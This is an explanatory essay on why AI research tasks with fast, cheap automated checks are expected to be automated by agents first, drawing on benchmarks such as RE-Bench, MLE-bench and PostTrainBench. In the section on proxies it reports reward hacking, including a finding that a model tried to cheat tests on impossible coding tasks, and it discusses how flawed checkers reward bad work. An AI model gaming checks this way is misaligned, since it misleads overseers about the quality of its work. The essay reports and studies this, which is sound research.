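# Why tasks with fast empirical feedback are expected to automate first

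## What fast feedback means and what the prediction says

Research automation means handing research work over from people to AI systems. In AI research, that work includes writing the code that trains models, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents.

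Many researchers expect agents to first take over the parts of this work whose results a machine can check quickly and cheaply. Parts that take a long wait or an expert's judgement to check should come later, and parts that nobody knows how to check may come last.

The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have each drawn up criteria along these lines. Ryan Greenblatt gave a three-level version in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering; Redwood is an AI safety organisation). The top level is tasks that are easy and cheap to check, where the agent can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them. The middle level is tasks that a company can score when it trains or evaluates a model, but that the agent can't easily check while it works. The bottom level is everything harder to check. He estimates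 that the drop from the top level to the middle is much larger than the drop from the middle to the bottom, so it matters a lot whether the agent can check its own work.

A "checker" here is anything that gives feedback automatically, such as a test suite, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Agents use checkers while they work. Developers also need them for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and only works if something can score a very large number of attempts.

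### What the word "fast" runs together

Feedback is information on how good an attempt was, and people who call it fast usually mean several things at once. Delay is the time until the feedback arrives. Resources per check are the computing, money or expert time needed to produce it. Noise is how much the feedback would change if somebody checked the same work again. Agreement is whether competent judges would agree on how good the work is. Fidelity is how closely the feedback reflects what one actually wants.

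Three jobs from AI research land in very different places on these properties: speeding up a training script (the program that trains a model), deciding whether an experiment supports its hypothesis, and judging whether a model would behave well in situations it has never met. A rough placing:

| | Speed up a training script | Decide whether an experiment supports its hypothesis | Judge how a model would behave in new situations |
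|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Minutes | Hours for one reader, years for a field | Until the situation arises |
| Cost per check | Minutes or hours of computing | Expert hours, or another experiment | Small for a stand-in test, possibly ruinous for the real one |
| Noise | Small, and repeat runs shrink it | Considerable | Unknown |
| Agreement | Near total | Partial | Low |
| Fidelity | Full for this script, uncertain for larger ones | Depends on the reader | Unknown for stand-in tests |

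The training script is the easiest to specify, because a public contest sets this task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight graphics processors (GPUs) until its prediction error on held-out text falls to a fixed level, and the fastest script wins. Checking a script therefore means measuring its error and its running time. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At that speed, a full check uses about eleven minutes of GPU time.

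Cheap checks matter because most ideas fail. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the result as about 16 hours of human work for each one per cent of speed-up, with most of those hours going into ideas that came to nothing. METR calls the estimate very uncertain. An agent can go through failures far faster. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company's agents made about 10,000 runs on a related track of the contest, at about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours a run. (These are the company's own figures. They show how many checks agents can use up and say little about originality, since METR warns that ideas for the contest may already be in the models' training data.)

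Work that a person has to grade gets far fewer verdicts. *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on how to test agents on hard-to-evaluate tasks, suggests that the grading over a task's lifetime shouldn't take much more effort than having a person do the task once. If one grading takes 5% of that effort, the task can be graded about 20 times. So the script gets something like 10,000 verdicts and the experiment gets 20, without considering how good the verdicts are.

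Delay and cost often go together, though they don't have to. A company that wants to know whether customers stay for six months pays almost nothing for the answer but has to wait six months for it. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss products such as self-driving cars, which have to be used in real conditions before they produce the failures that developers learn from. The public may also be unwilling to serve as test subjects for such products. The cost of feedback can also vary within the same kind of work. Greenblatt excludes many parts of full-scale training runs from his easy category, although they look just like the speedrun, because checking a change there takes expensive experiments.

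Two runs of the same script with different random starting values end with slightly different errors. Averaging *n* runs shrinks the random part by a factor of √*n*, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. That is practical when a check takes minutes. Averaging the judgments of ten reviewers of an experiment also reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of a belief that all ten share.

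This is why agreement needs to be distinguished from fidelity. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. The belief was wrong, but it persisted until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 dislodged it.

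Quick feedback can therefore mislead, and the speedrun is a mild example. It accurately measures whether a script is faster, but only partly measures whether the script helps to train large models. The contest model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and METR points out that what matters at 100 billion or more may be very different. Some gains do carry over. Muon, a method from the speedrun for updating parameters, was used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR expects that tricks that work only at small scale will mostly not be used in large models.

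Speedrun time is a proxy for progress on large models, meaning a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. A worse failure is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. This is an extreme setting because cheating is the only way to pass, but it does show that a checker with a gap in it will reward cheating.

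Slow feedback, on the other hand, can be decisive. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, uses the example of drug testing. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a body. Giving the drug to patients settles the question, but if it fails, this is discovered only after a patient has died. Feedback on research ideas can also be slow, though with less harm. It is hard to tell right away whether an idea is good, but Griffin notes that for work on making models more capable, benchmark scores eventually show this.

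The third job has no safe way to get even a late answer. The decisive check would be to put the model into the new situations and watch what it does, but that means trusting it first. So researchers use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or trials on weaker models, and many of these are quick and cheap. Judged on delay and cost alone, an honesty test looks about as good as the speedrun's clock. Strictly, though, the prediction is only that agents will first get good at whatever the check measures. Whether they also get good at the job depends on the check's fidelity to the job.

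### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarized much of this as a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. As Bowkis and colleagues restate it, a crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Drawing conclusions about the implications of a research paper is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, has more fuzzy tasks than research on capabilities.

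*Benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because the goal is unclear from tasks that are fuzzy because a clear goal is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues instead separate fuzzy tasks by how hard they are to supervise. One of their examples is spotting whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write down the rule, yet nearly everyone gives the same right answer, so they call the task easy to supervise. They call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" only when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. This second distinction seems more useful for forecasting automation, because training needs a reliable signal, and people looking at buses provide one without written criteria.

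The script is crisp. Interpreting an experiment is fuzzy, though opinions differ on how fuzzy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how it is judged. "Number-go-up" work is judged by whether a metric improved. "Normal science" is judged by whether the hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, and whether the mathematics is right. In "conceptual research", neither experiment nor proof settles much, and people have to rely on thinking it over. Carlsmith believes humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating normal science, while Bowkis and colleagues stress how often whole fields have judged wrongly. These views are more compatible than they seem, because fields can be wrong at a given moment and still correct themselves over decades of testing and revising. Bowkis and colleagues add that this correction works well where hypotheses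 are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in psychology. An agent that needs a verdict this afternoon can't wait for it. The third job is fuzzy and hard to supervise, and in its purest form it is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense.

A task's place on the spectrum isn't entirely fixed. The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs debate about an image in front of a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when marked right or wrong, but scores against a list of 14 requirements improved steadily from GPT-3.5 on. The early attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable in 2023 because of the models rather than the task itself. This evidence comes from a single task with three attempts per model, and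 the marker knew from the published experiment what a right answer looked like, whereas nobody has such a list for an experiment that hasn't been done yet.

### What "automate first" can mean

Someone who says agents will automate a job may mean that the agents will succeed at it half the time. The 50% time horizon uses this standard. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues timed people on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. A program scored every task, and the models did worse on "messier", less structured ones, so the usual measure of agents already favours checkable work.

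Or the claim may be that agents succeed reliably. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. On easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, Greenblatt expects a far wider gap by the end of 2026, with horizons of years to decades at 50% and more like hours or days at 90%. A checker makes a 50% success rate more useful because it can pick out a successful attempt from several, which a person would otherwise have to read. If attempts failed independently, five tries at 50% would produce at least one success 97% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because, as Greenblatt notes, the 50% mostly reflects some tasks being too hard for the model, and on those a later try is no more likely to succeed than the first.

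The most demanding meaning of "automate" is that people are no longer needed. Greenblatt uses a milestone called parity, at which a company would be better off dismissing everyone in a line of work than going back to the AI of 2020. People may still add something at parity, and he counts full automation as the point where losing them all would slow the work by only about 5%. He thought that by March 2026 agents could succeed about half the time at easily checked software tasks that take a person between a month and several years. His median date for parity in AI research as a whole is early 2031. Carlsmith distinguishes a further step, "hand-off", where people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good. AI could do research as well as the best human experts without hand-off having happened.

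Models can score highly well before any of this happens. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, and according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* the economic effects have stayed muted. Part of the reason may be that the work left to people limits the total gain. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike pictured automation advancing one type of task at a time, with people moving to whatever remains. If agents take a share *s* of the working time and need no human time themselves, output per person can rise by at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Leike wanted a share of 99% or 99.9%. The remaining work is likely to include research taste, the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and what the results mean. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is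 not solved*, puts taste-based decisions at only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. If the fraction were 5% (a number picked for illustration), output per person could rise at most twentyfold, however good agents became at the rest.

The speedrun shows that the meanings can differ widely even on a well-defined task. By April 2026, four of its 77 records credited an AI agent. METR found that all four also had a human contributor, with no way to tell how much that person had steered the work or how many attempts had failed. In a later test by Prime Intellect on the same kind of task, the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut training steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with the human record of 2,600. There is no comparable figure, at any success rate, for judging how a model would behave in new situations, because calculating one requires someone who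 can say which judgements were right.

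## The theoretical case that cheap checking speeds automation

Greenblatt explains his three-level ranking by noting that an AI company can use a check while it builds a model, and an agent can use one while it works on a task. In the Redwood Research post, he attributes agents' strong results on easily checked software tasks to the combination of these uses, which he says he had underrated. He had expected 50% time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's task suite, and now estimates they are around twenty times as long.

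### Checking while the model trains and checking while it works

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts. Karpathy's review of 2025, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, describes this as the major new stage of training that year. Models trained this way on mathematics and coding puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches.

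Companies also use scores in a slower way, as what Greenblatt calls an "outer loop" metric. People try different data, training settings or scaffolds, and keep whatever raises the benchmark score. This requires far fewer scores than reinforcement learning, so each score can take more resources to produce.

An agent can write its own test suite or benchmark and then spend a very long time using the results to improve its work. Mistakes show up as failing tests or lower scores, so most of them only waste some time. Several agents can write tests separately, or one agent can extend the suite as it works, which lowers the risk that a bad test spoils the whole result. According to Greenblatt, this loop works best when a good enough suite isn't too hard to write or run, and when the agent can improve its work bit by bit and see from the results what needs fixing. Many exactly specified programs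 that run entirely from the command line meet these conditions.

Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* makes a similar distinction and treats both uses of a checker as search. At work, the agent searches for a solution that passes the check. In training, the developer searches for a policy (a way of responding to problems) whose solutions pass the check on many practice problems. On this view, anyone with a checker can make a solver by adding a loop that proposes candidates until one passes, though how long that takes is an open question. A solver can't be turned into a checker in the same way, because it may never produce some correct solutions and so can't be used to test for them.

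### Why the first gap may be the larger one

Competition mathematics is an example of Greenblatt's middle level, where only the developer can easily score an attempt. A developer with the answer key can score a thousand attempts in a moment, but Kim points out that checking an answer without the key takes almost as much work as solving the problem.

Greenblatt hasn't measured either drop, but the one from the top level to the middle seems larger to him. If he's right, the agent's own testing currently helps more than the company's ability to train on that kind of task. His post suggests a reason. Agents often judge poorly and struggle to recognise their own mistakes, and he believes their judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general skill at acting on their own. An agent with mediocre judgement can still get by if it can see the score fall after a bad choice and choose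 again.

Recovering from mistakes also affects how fast time horizons grow. Suppose an agent makes serious mistakes at random, on average once every five hours of work, and a task fails if any of them goes unrepaired. If the agent repairs 90% of them, it makes one fatal mistake every 50 hours on average, and its 50% horizon is about 35 hours (50 × ln 2). If it repairs 95%, the horizon is 69 hours, and at 97.5% it is 139 hours. Each doubling takes half as large an improvement in the repair rate as the one before, and an agent that repaired every mistake would have no limit on its horizon. Greenblatt makes this argument in words, and thinks that agents have already reached the stage where each doubling is easier than the last on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas.

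The line between the top and middle levels isn't sharp, because an agent can sometimes build a check where nobody supplied one. In Kim's example, a coding task comes with written instructions but no tests, and the model can turn the instructions into test cases and then look for code that passes them. In principle these tests add no information, since the problem and the code already determine whether the code is correct. Kim derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information to it. The tests help because they save a checker with limited time a lot of computation. They are weaker than tests from outside, since a model that has misread the instructions will probably repeat the mistake in its tests. Kim expects home-made checks to be especially useful when a task has only a weak check as a whole but divides into parts with stronger ones.

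Greenblatt treats a task's need for new ideas as separate from how easy it is to check. An agent can build a large program with many routine parts piece by piece, testing as it goes. This works much less well for software that runs many processes at once or depends heavily on clever algorithms. Little of today's AI research is both easy to check and light on new ideas. Two examples are turning an exact specification of an experiment into fast code, and trying out prompts and scaffolds on a good, cheap benchmark. But machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive experiments or decent taste. His first guess is therefore that very strong performance on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. He adds that agents vastly beyond human level at easily checked work might speed up research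 massively, for instance by getting large improvements out of small experiments alone.

### What a faster check buys, in numbers

The figures in this part are invented for illustration, and they assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds 2% of the time, and that an agent spends all its time waiting for test results. In thirty days it can run 8,640 five-minute tests one after another, but only 15 two-day tests. Fifteen attempts give it a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁵). With 8,640 attempts it should expect more than 170 successes. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 attempts, which take about half a day with the fast test and 298 days with the slow one.

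The speed of a check matters more for agents than it did for people because agents produce attempts faster, so waiting for checks takes up a larger share of their total time. If a person needs ten days to write each attempt, replacing a five-minute test with a two-day test cuts the number of attempts by only about 17%. If an agent writes each attempt in an hour, the same change cuts the number by about 98%.

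An agent with enough computers could also run 149 slow tests in parallel and finish in two days. Spending more on computers saves time this way only when the attempts don't build on each other. An agent that has to learn from each result before choosing its next attempt can still make only 15 attempts a month.

Frequent checks also make long tasks more likely to succeed, because the agent can fix errors as it goes. Take a task of 50 steps, each of which the agent gets right 95% of the time. Without checks, it gets all 50 right 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If a perfect check follows every step and the agent may retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 88% of the time. This adds two or three steps on average. With a perfect check only at the end, the agent has to redo the whole task after any error. It would need 13 full runs on average, or 650 steps, compared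 with about 53 steps if it could check and retry each step until it was right. With one retry per step, a check that misses one bad step in five lowers the success rate from 88% to 55%.

Misses do even more damage when good attempts are rare. In the earlier problem with a 2% success rate, about 20 of every 1,000 attempts are good and 980 are bad. A fast checker that passes every good attempt and 5% of the bad ones would accept the 20 good attempts and 49 bad ones, so only 29% of accepted attempts would be good. If half of the attempts were good, 95% of the attempts the same checker accepted would be good. A flaw in a checker therefore hurts most on the hardest problems, where the agent depends most on search.

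This kind of flaw gets worse during training. If a developer rewarded every accepted attempt, 71% of the rewards would go to bad work, so the model would learn to produce more of the bad work that passes, and the share of bad attempts accepted would rise above 5%. But a checker that accepts some bad work can still be useful as a filter while the agent works. If the agent sends only accepted attempts on to an accurate two-day test, fifteen of these slow tests give it about a 99% chance of finding a success, compared with 26% without the filter.

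These numbers flatter the agent, because a problem that is simply too hard for it will defeat every attempt and every retry.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made part of this argument in *What can machine learning do?* (2017), before anyone was using language models as agents. They listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, the third of which was clear feedback with definable goals and metrics. They were mostly thinking of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that pair an input with the right output. If those outputs are human decisions, the program may learn people's mistakes, but a program that learns to diagnose skin cancer from later biopsy results can become more accurate than doctors.

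Their article also describes an early version of the generate-and-test loop, in which design software invented a heat exchanger that met requirements such as weight and cooling rate better than any human design. The software could do this because a simulator evaluated each candidate. They expected many tasks that people regard as creative to become automatable this way where the goal is clear and a machine can rate solutions as right or wrong, or at least as better or worse. People would then matter more for defining the goals.

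One of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's other criteria is now outdated. They thought machine learning would struggle with long chains of reasoning, except in Go and chess, where a computer can simulate games quickly and perfectly to create millions of labelled examples. Since then, as Karpathy's review describes, training on automatically checked mathematics and code has enabled models to produce much longer chains of reasoning. Feedback has therefore reduced this obstacle outside games too.

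The economist Daron Acemoglu applied a similar distinction to economic growth in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on each, and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He argued that even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from "easy-to-learn tasks", while hard-to-learn tasks depend on context in many ways and have no objective measure of success to learn from. The estimate uses data from before coding agents were any good, so the number deserves little weight today, but the warning still applies. If easily checked tasks are automated first, extrapolating from early successes will overstate later gains.

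*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by Jason Wei in July 2025, starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but an ordinary user can soon see whether it works. Wei sums up the idea in his "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

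Wei's law has five criteria:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

The first four criteria correspond roughly to the agreement, delay, cost and fidelity of feedback. The fifth is whether a failed attempt gives any hint about where to look next. Guessing a six-digit code can take a million tries if the lock shows only whether the whole code is right. If the lock also showed how many digits were correct, sixty tries would be enough, ten for each digit. Most benchmarks mark each problem only right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems still produces a graded score.

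He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. He describes AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, as a very effective form of guessing and checking. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. In ordinary machine learning, a program that fits one problem too closely is a failure, because it needs to do well on new problems. This doesn't matter for an unsolved scientific problem, where people want only a single solution.

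Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular, so there are very few results on hard-to-check tasks to compare with. He also gives no way to measure verifiability on a scale, so his law is best read as a claim about order, not literal proportionality. His boldest prediction is that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five criteria.

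Karpathy published his version of the argument in November 2025, and Simon Willison (2025) quotes its central passage. Karpathy focuses on how far an AI can "practice" a task. The practice environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. The last two conditions overlap with Wei's list, but the first is an addition. An agent can restore the files of a coding task in a second, but restarting a full-scale training run is very expensive, and customers who have used a bad product will remember it.

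### Whether checking really is easier than producing

In Wei's account, checking can take as long as doing the task, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more generally that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a selected sample. People who repeat it are often thinking of NP, which is, roughly, the class of computing problems whose solutions are easy to check. So they have only shown that checking is easier among problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no general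 method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Most of the people who replied to Wentworth accepted the logic but doubted that it mattered much. Someone who delegates work only needs to check the program they receive, not every possible program, and they can send it back if it's unclear or ask for a proof along with it. Likewise, it is hard to tell from the product of two large primes alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but easy if whoever made the number also supplies the primes. One respondent also pointed out that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that auditors often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

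Wentworth answered that these jobs only look easy because nobody expects reviewers and auditors to catch everything. Checking gets much harder when somebody is trying to hide a flaw. One reply was that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so AI systems could look for flaws and people could confirm them. But as another commenter objected, confirming flaws one at a time doesn't show that none are left.

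Wentworth's point does little to weaken the prediction about the order of automation, which requires only that some tasks have easy, faithful checks and others don't. But it matters a lot for how far automation can go. It also applies to agents that don't intend to deceive anyone, because training against a checker rewards whatever gets past it. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, handing alignment research over to AI makes sense. If it isn't, Wentworth expects the work to be bad in ways that the people who asked for it don't know to look for. He thinks most of the goods in his house already have flaws of this kind.

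### Rival explanations

Even if agents do best on easily checked tasks, the ease of checking may not be the reason. Software has several other advantages, and one is that large projects split into parts. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that it is nearly impossible to divide a one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project and build the parts in parallel. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are really collections of few-week tasks, just as an elementary school test with a hundred questions is a hundred thirty-second tasks. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size.

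This argument and Greenblatt's argument about recovering from mistakes both predict that time horizons will grow faster and faster, so the growth curve can't show which is right. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would take to do it, which would remove the effect of dividing up the task.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post applied the same idea to his examples. Agents are good at rewriting an existing program so that it passes a fixed set of tests, but a huge team of people who each knew very little about the project could do this too. Each person would pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, and fix it. People can also split up the search for security holes, since each can look in a different place. The commenter thought this explained the results better than training did, and expected agents to do less well on tasks that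 are hard to split up. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon on his tasks would be more like a few days if one compared agents with a team whose members each work on the project only briefly.

But the people in this imagined team need the tests to decide what to fix next and to make sure they haven't broken anything else. So divisibility is mainly an alternative to the claim about training. It is much less of an alternative to the claim about agents checking their own work, because easy checking is part of what makes these tasks so divisible.

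It is also unclear how many projects divide so neatly. Cotra doubts that the approach will work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough for people who don't know the bigger picture might itself take two months. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that software projects don't decompose into tasks, and that AI still lacks high-level skills that people use throughout the day without putting them on a to-do list. If this is true of ordinary projects, the ones on which agents do so well are unusual, probably in large part because they have exact specifications and ready-made tests.

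Another possible explanation is that models have seen a great deal of code in training. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed large data sets as a separate criterion, and Greenblatt's strongest claims concern tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. In the arithmetic above, more data would raise the 2% chance that an attempt succeeds, while fast checking raises the number of attempts. The effects of data and checking are hard to separate, because a developer who can score attempts automatically can also generate as many labelled examples as they can pay for, as with Go. Training data alone also can't explain how a system like AlphaEvolve improves on the best known solution to an open problem, since the better solution wasn't in the data.

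Automation also depends on abilities unrelated to checking. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. METR's method requires scoring each attempt as a success or failure, so the visual tasks could be scored too. If a model can't see the button it needs to click, its chance of success on each attempt may be close to zero, and fast checking won't make up for that. Greenblatt's easy category leaves out tasks that need vision.

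Finally, AI companies may put the most effort into the tasks that are worth the most to them. Coding earns them money and also speeds up their own research. There is little evidence on this. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, but what a client pays for a job is a poor guide to what an AI company chooses to train on. Greenblatt's more relevant estimate is that time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If value to the developer were the main cause, models should do especially well on the developers' own work. The estimate is rough, though, and companies' internal tasks may be harder for other reasons. Value seems more likely to influence which of the checkable tasks companies work on first.

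Agents do especially well at rewriting existing software, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the task is easy to check, easy to divide, familiar from training data and valuable. Tasks with only some of these properties would give better evidence. A formal proof of a difficult conjecture is easy to check but hard to divide. A review of a thousand scientific papers is easy to divide and similar to plenty of text in the training data, but its conclusions are hard to check. If agents master such proofs long before such reviews, that would favour checking as the explanation.

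## Experiments with agents on automatically scored machine-learning tasks

Researchers have built benchmarks from ordinary machine-learning work to measure how well agents perform when a program scores the result. Designers give the agent something to improve, limits on time and computing, and usually a way to check its score as it works. They then compare its final score with what skilled people achieved on the same problem.

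*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model (a language model that has only learned to continue text) into a useful assistant. The agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven tests to improve it on, a script that runs the test, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. It gets no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model, and a language model checks for violations. The agent's model is compared with the official version, which the base model's developer post-trained.

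Other benchmarks start the agent with a working program, hide the score until the end, or set the same time limit for people and agents. These choices affect how the results should be interpreted.

### One task from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions.

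The agent wrote a list of seven steps, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the base model on 20 HumanEval problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and wrote a program to train the model on it. The program discarded any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, so that the model wouldn't train on the test.

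The agent first planned to train on 203,178 exercises, going through them twice. After five hours and 43 minutes, training was 38% done, with nine hours to go, and the command timed out. The agent checked the time and, with just under four hours left, started again with 20,000 exercises and one pass. This training finished, but the test script crashed because a settings file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs the file because it also handles images, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more, on 30,000 exercises, and reached 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage.

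In all that time the agent saw only three scores. The test is quick to run, but each new score required a newly trained model, and training took up most of the day. Calling such a task fast to check leaves out the time it takes to produce a model to check. The agent also missed some feedback. A few minutes into the first run, it could have worked out from the training speed that the run couldn't finish in time.

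### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR designed RE-Bench (2024) to compare agents and people given the same amount of time. It has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, each meant to take an expert about eight hours, and a program scores every solution on a continuous scale. The human experts were told to get the best score they could.

With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agents. Scoring was equally fast at both time limits, so fast feedback alone can't explain which group scored higher. Fast feedback helped agents that could write and test code much faster than people, but the agents of 2024 soon ran out of useful ways to use it.

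Kwa and colleagues give a clue to what was going wrong. They sorted failed runs from their wider set of tasks by cause. An early GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 runs, so it was getting feedback and not using it. With o1, a later OpenAI model, this happened in only 2 of 32 runs. But 16 of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, often by submitting work without checking it. (o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.)

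Kwa and colleagues also used RE-Bench to calculate their time horizons, after converting each score to a pass or fail. The pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This hid much of the agents' progress, because a solution most of the way to the human average still counted as a failure.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and cites METR's finding of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The best models therefore now complete eight-hour tasks more often than not. But these figures are averages over all of METR's tasks, so they don't show whether people would still outperform models on RE-Bench with 32 hours.

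### MLE-bench and competition medals

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of work and compares agents' scores with those of far more people. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where contestants build models to make predictions from a data set. In one, they predict how fast an mRNA vaccine will degrade. Chan and colleagues estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than two hours to produce a sensible solution to each of 22 competitions, and more than ten hours for each of 15 others, not counting the time to train models.

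An agent has 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. A program grades its predictions on held-back data, places the result on the competition's final leaderboard, and awards bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's rules. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. The human contestants often had weeks or months, but many had older tools.

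In MLE-bench, unlike in PostTrainBench, the agent can't see its score. It can check whether its file is in the right format, whereas Kaggle contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. The agent therefore has to estimate how good a solution is, for example by testing it on training data it has set aside. This puts MLE-bench near the border between Greenblatt's top two levels.

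OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle problems. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. The general-purpose scaffolds often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. Part of the result therefore came from the scaffold, which kept the model using its feedback.

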